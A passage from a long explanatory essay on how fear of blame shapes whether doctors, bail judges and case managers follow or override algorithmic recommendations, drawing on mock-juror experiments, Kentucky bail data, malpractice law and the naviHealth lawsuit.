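| Reports no bleed | Missed bleed: 50.0% | Needless scans or treatment: not tested |

A radiologist looking at an AI flag has to compare the two outcomes in the first row. But the experiment didn't test how jurors would treat her if she accepted a false alarm and further tests or treatment harmed the patient. It also left out the corresponding case in the second row, in which the AI clears the scan and the radiologist raises a false alarm of her own.

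The missing figure for false alarms is probably low, since a false alarm usually leads to a day of worry and an extra scan, and few people would sue over that. Radiologists would then be blamed far more for overriding a flag than for following one. But a missed bleed does far more harm than a false alarm, so some caution about dismissing flags is right for the patient. The experiment cannot show whether blame makes radiologists more cautious than the patient's interest requires.

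The chemotherapy experiments include harm after both accepting and rejecting the same recommendation, but their results can't go into the rule. The results are ratings on a seven-point scale, not probabilities of losing a lawsuit, so dividing 5.77 by 3.87 doesn't show how many times safer one decision is than the other.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

The penalty for a failed override also depends on how the radiologist reached her decision. The same research group tested this with 282 participants and published the results in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a patient who arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flags the brain scan, but the radiologist finds no bleeding. The patient then receives a blood thinner and suffers irreversible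 brain damage.

For half of the participants, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. For the rest, she read it first without the AI and then again with it. She reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. Of the 142 people who judged the single reading, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who judged the double reading.

The first figure is close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment, which used the same case. The second is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient when there was no AI. Reading the scan first may therefore remove most of the AI penalty, but a comparison between separate experiments is only suggestive.

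It isn't clear which part of the double reading helped. The radiologist looked twice, which may have seemed more careful, and she also formed an opinion before the AI could influence her. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need a version in which she reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's result. If jurors mainly reward the extra effort, a quick second look at every flagged scan might be enough. If they reward independence, the radiologist must read every scan before she knows which ones the AI has flagged.

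An earlier independent reading can also count against the radiologist. Suppose she first reports a bleed, then changes her mind after seeing the AI's all-clear. If the patient does have a bleed, the file will show that she was right until she deferred. Jurors might judge that more harshly than a mistake she shared with the AI from the start, which would make following the AI less safe for her. The experiment tested only a radiologist who was wrong on both readings.

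Double reading takes time, so it costs money even when nothing goes wrong. According to Penn State, Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the study, says results like these help hospitals weigh such costs when they buy AI tools, set workflows or decide whether to settle a case.

### What negligence law asks of a doctor

A patient suing for negligence must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor and thereby caused the injury, so a wrong decision alone is not enough. In the United States, that standard has traditionally depended on custom, or what doctors normally do. As Tobia and colleagues explain, courts in some states now ask more broadly what a reasonable physician would do, and jurors often have to choose between opposing medical experts.

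The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that malpractice law favours customary care over AI advice. If a doctor gives an unusual treatment because an AI recommended it, and the patient is harmed, she may be liable for departing from custom. If she rejects the advice and gives the usual treatment, following custom protects her. Their argument implies that doctors will be blamed more for following unusual advice than for rejecting it, and so will ignore some advice that would have helped their patients.

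Tobia and colleagues tested this view with a chemotherapy case that closely followed one devised by Price, Gerke and Cohen, and their mock jurors did not share it. The view could still be right about the law, because a judge can end a case before it reaches a jury if everyone agrees that the doctor gave standard care. Mock jurors gave the doctor who rejected the unusual dose a score of only 4.55, but in practice her case might never reach a jury.

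Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, by contrast, predicted in 2019 that malpractice law will require doctors in some fields to use machines once the machines are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. That would not oblige them to follow the machines' advice, but a doctor who overrides a tool that everyone agrees is better than she is will have trouble explaining a mistake. The three authors warn in their article's subtitle of "tort-induced over-reliance" on machine learning.

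Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, replies that an AI's better average performance does not by itself create a duty under English law to use or follow it. Under the test English courts apply, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. The test comes from a 1957 case in which a patient sued after being injured during electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraints. The court found no negligence because doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use them. In a 1997 case, the House of Lords made clear that the medical opinion must also have a logical basis.

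Berz gives several reasons why accuracy figures aren't enough to determine what is reasonable. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor using it. It may also do well overall but badly for patients with rare conditions or from groups underrepresented in its training data. A doctor who can't find out why the AI made a recommendation can't judge whether it suits her patient, and Berz says negligence law is about that patient rather than the average.

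Berz argues that a doctor could have a duty to follow an AI's recommendation if the AI has regulatory approval, suits the case, is backed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, and its recommendation comes with reasons the doctor can understand. Even then, departing from the recommendation would not automatically be negligent. The doctor would have to justify the decision with evidence, such as a mismatch between the patient and the people whose data trained the AI, rather than general unease.

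Following the AI could also be negligent under this approach. A doctor might be liable if she used the tool outside its intended purpose, or if its heat map contradicted its conclusion and she ordered no further tests. But relying on an endorsed tool within its limits would normally count as reasonable practice. Even a rule designed to protect clinical judgement therefore leaves a blame asymmetry, because a doctor has to justify overriding an endorsed tool but usually does not have to justify following it.

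Keeping no record of the AI's advice would not solve her problem. Berz points to an English appeal in which the court treated a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out required noise assessments. Judges could similarly draw conclusions against a doctor or hospital that should have kept AI records and didn't. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

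Verdicts give little guidance because, according to Tacconelli and colleagues, there are too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study directly. However, the first lawsuits over new imaging technologies have tended to come sooner over time. Berlin's 1995 study of lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois, found that the first suit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, but only four years after MRI was.

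Contracts can affect who is held liable. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. According to Medical Brief, Cohen has since said that patients may also struggle to learn how a product works or to prove that it caused the harm, and that the doctor, hospital and developer may blame one another. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who worked with Cohen on the same report, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve the legal questions.

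### Would protecting doctors who follow AI make deference worse?

Many doctors feel they risk blame whatever they do. Shefali Patil, the management scholar quoted in the first section, and two co-authors argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that doctors face blame both for wrongly following an AI and for wrongly overriding it, and could avoid it only by knowing in advance which recommendations to trust. The mock-juror results support this, since about half of the jurors in the bleed case blamed a radiologist who had made the same mistake as the AI. The results also suggest that one of these errors often draws more blame than the other.

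The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, has proposed new liability rules. Doctors have a growing stake in them, as 81% of physicians in the association's latest survey used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023 (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*).

In late October 2026 the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) explains that the framework also targets contract terms that shift a developer's legal costs onto its customers. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that doctors should not be the last barrier between a faulty system and the patient, because they do not control many aspects of how companies build AI and hospitals install it.

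The AMA went further in November. Bettelheim reports that it called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and technology companies that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

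There is a good case for some of this. A doctor may be unable to tell that an AI based its recommendation on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results, which is one of the AMA's own examples. If the developer can prevent such an error and she can't, making her pay for it will not prevent many errors. Requiring developers to carry insurance would also help ensure that injured patients receive compensation.

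But protection that covers only harm from following an AI would widen the blame asymmetry. Suppose a doctor faces equal blame for wrongly following an AI and wrongly overriding it, so she overrides whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. If a new law removed three-quarters of the blame for wrongly following, the threshold rule implies that she would override only when she was more than 80% sure the AI was wrong. If the law removed all of that blame, a doctor who cared only about blame would never override. One who cared as much about the patient's outcome as about the blame for wrongly overriding would still need to be 67% sure.

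Many AI tools are meant to support a doctor's judgement, so a doctor who considers the advice and rejects it may be using the tool "as intended". But a court could still decide that she, and not the product, injured the patient, and the November proposal, as Bettelheim describes it, protects a doctor only when the product causes the injury. An earlier AMA policy brief described the problem more broadly, as liability for "the use or non-use of AI tools".

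The proposal's disclosure rules could partly offset this. A radiologist who knew that half of a product's warnings were false could tell the jury. In the bleed case, that information cut the share of jurors siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. It would help her less if the product's warnings were usually right. A hospital made responsible for the products it requires might choose better ones, or it might put more pressure on doctors to follow their advice so that it could pass any claim on to the developer.

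### From mock verdicts to doctors' decisions

Participants in these experiments read almost identical stories, so a difference in their answers must come from the detail that changed. But they read only a few paragraphs and answered alone, while real jurors hear competing experts, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case until they reach a verdict. That discussion might correct an exaggerated faith in AI, or it might help a confident majority impose that faith on the rest.

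The samples also lost many people. In the follow-up on chemotherapy, Tacconelli and colleagues kept 1,202 of 2,291 US adults after removing those who had not finished or had failed attention checks, but real juries include people who misunderstand the evidence. All the results come from three medical scenarios, and two of the experiments used the same brain bleed case.

Every patient in the experiments was harmed, so the results measure blame after harm and not a doctor's overall legal risk, which she can also reduce by preventing harm. Suppose she thinks that an AI's recommendation has a 30% chance of injuring her patient and her own choice has a 10% chance. If injured, the patient would have a 20% chance of winning a case if she had followed the AI and a 50% chance if she had overridden it. Her risk of losing a case is then 6% if she follows the AI and 5% if she overrides it, so overriding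 is safer for the patient and slightly safer for her, despite the much harsher blame. Tobia and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and it suggests that defensive deference is most likely when a doctor has only moderate doubts about the AI.

Patients must also find out what the AI advised before its advice can affect a lawsuit. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, an experiment on how people respond when an AI and a radiologist disagree about a lung scan, notes that health systems have no standard template for reporting AI use to patients. If hospitals start including the AI's findings in the results that patients read, it will be much easier for patients to notice when a doctor wrongly overrode the AI.

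None of these experiments observed a doctor deciding whether to follow an AI. Surveys do show that radiologists worry about being sued. In a survey of breast-imaging specialists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% named lawsuits as a source of stress, the third most common source. In a European survey described in the same article, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. But a radiologist may worry about lawsuits and still report what she believes. To measure whether the worry affects her decisions, a study would need her legal risk to change while the cases and the software stayed the same.

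Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors calculate their legal risk case by case. They expect malpractice law to influence doctors mainly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' demands. For example, a radiologist who has never thought about a jury might still defer to the AI because her hospital requires a written explanation for every override.

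## Do judges use risk scores as cover?

Some judges say they use risk scores as cover, but it is less clear how often this changes their decisions. In 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended against money bail for most defendants, and judges then demanded it less often, even though they could already learn each defendant's risk level. One explanation is that the legislature would now share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. Yet in experiments, members of the American public blamed a judge who released someone on an algorithm's advice as much as, or slightly more than, a judge who did so without advice.

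### Why only one kind of mistake is visible

A bail decision determines whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant without conditions, set conditions such as electronic monitoring, demand money, or refuse release. She is supposed to choose the least restrictive option that will get the defendant back to court and protect the public, and often has only a few minutes to decide.

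When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can see it when she jails someone who would have caused no trouble. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. There is no way to find out whether he would have come to court without bail.

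A judge who wrongly follows a recommendation to detain faces almost no blame, so F in the first section's blame threshold is close to zero, and she has a defensive reason to follow the recommendation however much she doubts it. When the recommendation is to release, D is close to zero instead, because she faces almost no blame for wrongly overriding it, and this gives her a defensive reason to override. A judge who cared only about blame would therefore detain everyone, with or without an algorithm.

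Judges can be far more lenient than fear of blame alone would suggest. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where 83% of defendants were released before trial. Judges there released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained only 12% of those it recommended releasing. The law, crowded jails and sympathy for defendants can all counteract the fear of blame.

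### A checklist with twelve questions

The tools in these studies are simple scoring systems. Between March 2011 and July 2013, Kentucky used a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A court employee added up the points, from 0 to 24, and told the judge over the phone only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

For example, a defendant with another case pending gets seven points. He gets two more for having no verified local address, two for past misdemeanour convictions and two for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. His total of 13 makes him a moderate risk. If he also can't prove that he has a means of support, he gets one more point and becomes a high risk.

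A checklist leaves out much of what a judge can learn about a case. A manager at the Bail Project, a group that helps defendants get out of jail, told The Intercept (2020) that her homeless clients do return to court with the group's help, although Kentucky's tool counted the lack of an address against them. A judge who knows what the tool ignores can easily explain overriding it. Overriding a system that had read the whole file and given reasons would be harder to explain to a critic, so findings about checklist tools may not carry over to newer AI.

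Judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw two simple scores from 1 to 6. Angelova and colleagues found that, among released defendants, these scores predicted misconduct (a missed court date or another arrest before trial) almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

### What happened in Kentucky

A Kentucky law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

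The legislature recommended against money bail for every score below 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail, so the recommendation reflected a policy goal as well as the tool's predictions. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been sparing only about a third of all defendants from money bail. A recommendation that matched the judges' existing habits would have covered only scores below 4.

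Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. If recommendations matter only because they inform judges about risk, the law should have changed nothing, since judges could already see the risk levels. If recommendations also make a visible mistake less damaging to the judge, money bail should have become rarer for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones.

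In Albright's model, a judge weighs her expected loss from misconduct after a lenient decision against her expected loss from jailing someone. Suppose she loses 100 units if there is misconduct and 10 if someone is jailed, and half of those who must pay stay in jail. She then demands money if she thinks the chance of misconduct is above 5%. If the recommendation halves the blame for misconduct, she demands money only above 10%. She therefore stops demanding money from defendants between 5% and 10%, although her opinion of their risk hasn't changed.

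Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions, excluding offences for which the same law required police to stop making arrests. One comparison used high-risk defendants to estimate what would have happened without a recommendation. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points more than the share for high-risk defendants, a relative increase of about 50%.

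The other comparison covered only defendants near the cut-off between 13 and 14 points, who were almost equally risky. After the law, judges spared those just below the cut-off 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. But the recommendation didn't cause all of that gap, because defendants just above the cut-off also carried the label "high risk" and were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences had existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, or roughly 40% of the 16% rate for defendants who scored 14.

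A remaining problem is that the law also required judges to consider risk levels, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to the levels for the first time. To estimate how often judges had ignored them, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing it changed the rate of lenient decisions by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after. If every judge reacts to labels in the same way, judges were using the levels in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

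New attention to the labels in the other 20% of cases could explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation itself therefore accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. The earlier figure of 50% covers all low- and moderate-risk defendants, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the correction. The range also leaves out statistical error, which could be considerable because Albright had less than three months of decisions from before the law.

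A simpler check avoids this calculation by looking at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero. Judges learned nothing new from being told that these defendants were low risk. Before the law, judges spared 66% of them from money bail, and the law raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

### Was it cover?

Albright's results rule out the idea that recommendations only inform judges about risk. They fit the idea that judges felt safer from blame, but at least three other explanations fit them too:

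- **A default.** Judges may have accepted the recommendation because it took less effort than giving a reason, especially on a short phone call.
- **Obedience.** Judges may have complied because the recommendation was in a state law, whatever they expected the public to think.
- **A new norm.** The law may have persuaded judges that moderate risk doesn't justify demanding money. McLaughlin and Spiess's theory allows for recommendations that change what a decision maker prefers as well as what she believes.

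The increase was between 10 and 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. This is consistent with judges fearing blame less, but it would also occur if some judges simply accepted the default set by the law.

The effect's duration is more informative. A 2018 evaluation by the law professor Megan Stevenson, as Esthappan (2024) summarises it in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support for the tool faded. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges changed their sentences after a risk tool was introduced but later relied on it less. A judge can point to a law for as long as it is in force, so judges who wanted cover should have kept using the tools. The decline might instead mean that judges were being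 obedient and stopped once nobody was checking. But they could still have been seeking cover if they stopped using the tools because they no longer believed the law would protect them.

Kentucky's judges usually rejected the law's advice to spare low- and moderate-risk defendants from money bail, even though the law supported judges who followed it. American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the median judge spared only 37% of these defendants. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. The increase was small partly because many defendants who had to pay bail could do so. If judges demanded money mainly because they feared blame, the law evidently removed only a small part of that fear.

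A 2019 study described by The Intercept found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommendation for a moderate score and demand cash bail from Black defendants than from white ones. The law protected judges equally in both cases, so that protection can't explain the difference unless judges expected more blame when a Black defendant reoffended.

If Albright is right that judges gained cover, it may have made their decisions in Kentucky less defensive. A judge who had been requiring money bail only because she feared bad press could now do what she thought was right. But another judge may have deferred defensively, releasing people she considered dangerous because the legislature would share the blame. Both would have contributed to the 15-point rise, and the court records don't show what either judge believed.

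### What judges say about their scores

Interviews provide more direct evidence that judges think about cover. From July 2022 to July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts, two of them in counties where judges stand for re-election. One judge admitted that when a victim wanted the defendant locked up, the judge would justify deciding otherwise by saying that the risk assessment and the law guided the court's decision.

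Judges in another court described a rule, named after the local newspaper, of avoiding any decision that might appear in it the next day. They worried about releasing someone who would then hurt somebody. Esthappan found no comparable way for the public to hold them accountable for jailing people needlessly.

Esthappan also spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of the courts. Judges usually opened by saying that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When they departed from a score, they said "despite" the score and briefly gave their own view of the case. One judge interrupted a defence lawyer who was citing a low score. The judge detained the defendant because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool did not count.

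In these examples, the judges seem to have made up their minds first, then mentioned or dismissed the score depending on whether it supported their decision. A judge who does this uses the score as cover without deferring to it. However, the judge who resisted victims' demands might have decided differently without the score.

Lack of time also gave judges a reason to follow the scores. One told Esthappan that the scores were most useful when he had rushed into court without reading the file. Relying on them for this reason is closer to automation bias than to defensive deference, but the court records would look the same in either case.

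### When an election is near

If judges follow recommendations to protect themselves, they should follow them more when they have more to lose. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this using competitive partisan elections for judges. The data covered 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced re-election in 2017, and the other 38 served as a comparison group to account for changes that affected the whole court.

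The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, and over the whole period judges released about two-thirds of those defendants. But just before the election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The election is the most likely cause, since the judges' skill and the algorithm are unlikely to have changed and changed back within a few months.

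It is harder to tell whether the judges wanted cover or wanted to look tough. A judge seeking cover would worry that a rival could say she had ignored a warning in the file, while a judge who wanted to look tough would jail more high-risk defendants even if no algorithm had flagged them, because they are the most likely to embarrass her. Elections can affect sentencing even without an algorithm. Sentencing follows the electoral calendar in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, though there is very little sign of this in six other states with elected judges.

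A sharper test would compare defendants just above and just below the score at which the algorithm recommends detention. If judges want cover, the gap in detention rates between the two groups should grow before an election. If they only want to look tough, detention should rise by similar amounts in both groups.

Pretrial misconduct changed little before the election, so Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny of this kind does not make judges use algorithms more effectively. But a real benefit might have been too small to detect. About 200 of every 1,000 defendants had a recommendation to detain. If judges jailed 20 more of them, and 30% of those 20 would otherwise have missed court or been rearrested, misconduct would fall by only six cases per 1,000 defendants, and 14 people who would have done neither would also be jailed.

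### How good are judges' overrides?

Defensive deference is most harmful when the judge's own opinion is better than the recommendation. That was seldom true in the mid-Atlantic city, where Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better.

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, which protects judges from blame but also made this estimate difficult. The court assigned cases to its 62 judges almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the researchers used their cases to estimate how often everyone below that score would miss court or be rearrested, including the people stricter judges jailed. They then used the pattern across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the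 algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing as many people as each judge did.

Holding the number of releases fixed matters because a strict judge may assess risk well but tolerate less of it. At the same release rates, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked defendants at random, though that figure is imprecise. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone.

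So in this court, pressure to follow the algorithm could improve decisions on average, even if judges gave in to it only to protect themselves. The harm would come from discouraging the 10% of judges whose overrides help. Counting overrides would not identify those judges, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. In a survey, the 10% said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

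Some of the bad overrides may have been defensive. The weaker judges jailed more low-risk defendants after a different defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright suggests that such events may also increase public scrutiny and so make lenient mistakes worse for the judge. If so, a recommendation to release gave these judges too little cover to overcome their fear of such a mistake.

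Different priorities don't seem to explain the judges' poor results. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### Does the public accept the excuse?

A risk score gives a judge cover only if the people evaluating the judge accept it as an excuse. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the American public accepts it, using a story about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then causes another drunk-driving accident and kills a pedestrian. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

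In some versions the judge decided alone. In others she had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed a recommendation of probation or went against a recommendation of prison. The main analysis combined two samples, one of 923 people recruited in June 2021 and one of 1,842.

Participants blamed both judges who received the algorithm's advice slightly more than the judge who decided alone. The increase was about 9% of the scale for the judge who agreed with the advice and about 6% for the judge who rejected it. The difference between those two increases could easily be due to chance, and so could the differences between advice from an algorithm and advice from a probation officer. Participants blamed the algorithm when its advice was wrong, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. The advice also had no effect on whether they would vote for the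 judge.

In March 2022 the same researchers repeated the main versions with 1,423 other people. Both effects were in the same direction but smaller, and neither was statistically significant. The algorithm's advice probably made little difference to the blame.

The average doesn't show how much blame varied with participants' trust in experts. Those who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame to a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice than those who trusted experts least. People who distrust experts may see ignoring an algorithm as good sense. Most participants did not trust experts enough to blame a judge more for overriding the algorithm.

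The second study also suggests why agreeing with the algorithm doesn't reduce the blame on a judge. Participants who read that the judge had agreed were more likely to say that she should have relied more on her own judgement. One said of judges that "they hold the office". Participants who held this view blamed her more, and by the study's estimate it accounts for about two-thirds of the extra blame for agreeing. That estimate is shaky, because the extra blame was itself small enough to be due to chance.

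Mock jurors, by contrast, usually blame doctors more for rejecting an AI's advice than for following it. People may expect a judge to use her own judgement in a way they don't expect of a doctor. The scenarios also differ in other ways, including that the judge's case involves someone's choice to drive drunk, while the doctor's involves only reading a scan.

### Why judges might still want cover

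These experiments don't contradict the evidence from Kentucky, because judges respond to the blame they expect. A judge may overestimate how well an algorithm would protect her, and she has little chance to correct the mistake. Released defendants rarely commit crimes serious enough to make the news, and a judge who always makes the safe choice never learns how the public would have reacted to a riskier one.

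A judge may also worry about people other than the average member of the public. A victim, a reporter or a rival candidate can look up the algorithm's recommendation and repeat it. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics complained partly that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. In a close election, a judge might worry about the voters who trust experts most, even if other voters would approve of her overriding the algorithm.

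Kentucky's judges could also say that they had followed a law, which is a better excuse than having followed an algorithm, the only one available to the judge in the experiments. Albright cites a report that judges in New York routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Voters may accept that excuse more readily because a legislature, unlike software, can be held accountable for its decisions, but Ozer and colleagues did not test this.

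The election result can be explained without assuming that judges use risk scores as cover. A judge worried about an election already has a reason to jail a high-risk defendant, even if voters ignore the algorithm's recommendation. The experiments compared the blame for releasing someone with and without advice, and the algorithm added little. But they couldn't include blame for jailing someone needlessly, because nobody can know that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

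Where judges do want cover, that desire seems to have had a limited effect on their decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, concludes that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. A judge who ignores a score can give her reasons in a few words, and usually no supervisor checks them.

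## How do supervisors, targets and public correction change the rate of overrides?

Workplace rules can make overrides rarer even where nobody expects a lawsuit, by making it more work to disagree with an AI than to agree, or by making agreement part of the job. The best-documented case is naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, which in 2023 set staff a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the days an algorithm predicted. Public correction can change the kind of mistakes people make more than the number. After tennis players gained the right to have a camera system check close calls, umpires made about as many mistakes as before, but more of one kind and fewer of the other.

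### What a form or a signature costs

Suppose a nurse can follow an alert with one click but must write a reason if she overrides it. The extra effort enters the first section's blame threshold as a cost k, which she pays only for overriding. If either kind of mistake costs her the same amount m, she overrides only if

qm + k < (1 − q)m, or equivalently q < 1/2 − k/(2m).

When m is 10 and k is 2, the threshold is 0.4, so she overrides only if she is more than 60% sure that the AI is wrong. If m drops to 2, the threshold is zero and she never overrides. Paperwork therefore deters overrides most in routine cases, where a single mistake matters little to the person deciding, even if thousands of such mistakes matter a great deal to patients.

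Getting a supervisor's signature also takes effort, but the supervisor may then share the blame if the override fails. Suppose the nurse expects 30 units of blame for a failed override and 10 for a mistake made by following the AI. She then overrides only when she is more than 75% sure the AI is wrong. If getting a signature is as undesirable to her as 2 units of blame, but reduces her blame for a failed override to 10, she needs to be only 60% sure. Requiring approval could therefore lead to more overrides than letting her decide alone, provided that supervisors are willing to sign.

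### The targets at naviHealth

naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates how long she will need in a nursing home. That is a prediction and not a recommendation, but a performance target can turn it into one.

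For a 2023 investigation reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, obtained internal documents that set targets for case managers, who are mostly nurses and therapists. The 2022 target was to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted, and the 2023 target was 1%. The targets applied to patients as a group, so in 2023, ten patients with a predicted total of 100 days could stay no more than 101 days between them.

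The change from 3% to 1% may overstate how much stricter the target became. The 2023 document included "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, but the 2022 document did not mention them. If naviHealth had previously left them out, including them gave case managers some extra days for other patients.

A 1% target also makes more sense for a whole company than for one employee. Suppose the predictions average 17 days and are right on average, but the stays patients need vary around them with a standard deviation of six days. A case manager with 30 patients a month who gave each one the right stay would still exceed the target in about 44% of months. A company that did the same for 10,000 patients would almost never exceed it.

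A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the target was based on company-wide data, that it was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients. Former case managers gave a different account. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom naviHealth fired in 2023, said her supervisors held her personally to the 3% target and then to the 1% target. She said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

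Former employees gave other reasons besides fear of discipline for keeping to the predicted date. Another case manager, who had 27 patients and had 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly. Case managers also said that most of their requests for longer stays failed. A supervisor conceded that one of the doctors who ruled on these requests "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", which would give case managers little reason to argue for an exception. Several former employees thought the algorithm was useful and objected only to how managers applied it, so some of the agreement with the predicted dates was probably sincere. These are the recollections of a few people, most of them anonymous, and they can't show how often case managers departed from those dates.

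One training document told case managers how to respond when nursing-home staff argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to say that the algorithm had compared her with similar patients, and then ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair to ask once, but it makes whoever has the private signal justify departing from the algorithm's estimate, while nobody has to justify the estimate itself.

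### What the lawsuit has shown so far

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion, and that it disciplined and fired those who deviated. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies this.

In February, UnitedHealth Group gave a fuller account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, as the court papers call the case managers, are allowed to approve care but not deny it. Only its roughly 122 doctors can deny care, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict. It therefore argued that the coordinators' performance targets could show nothing about how the doctors decided.

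Even if this account is accurate, a target could affect what happens to patients. The company says the only coverage decision a coordinator may make is to approve more days. If she is worried about meeting her target, she can instead refer the case to a doctor, who may deny it.

In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 (*Order*, 2026). The judge called the documents about coordinators "directly relevant", but deferred the question of whether the company used nH Predict to decide coverage. The order also cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the contractor and the tool were introduced together,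 the rise can't be attributed to the algorithm alone, and it is even weaker evidence about the effect of targets that date from 2022 and 2023.

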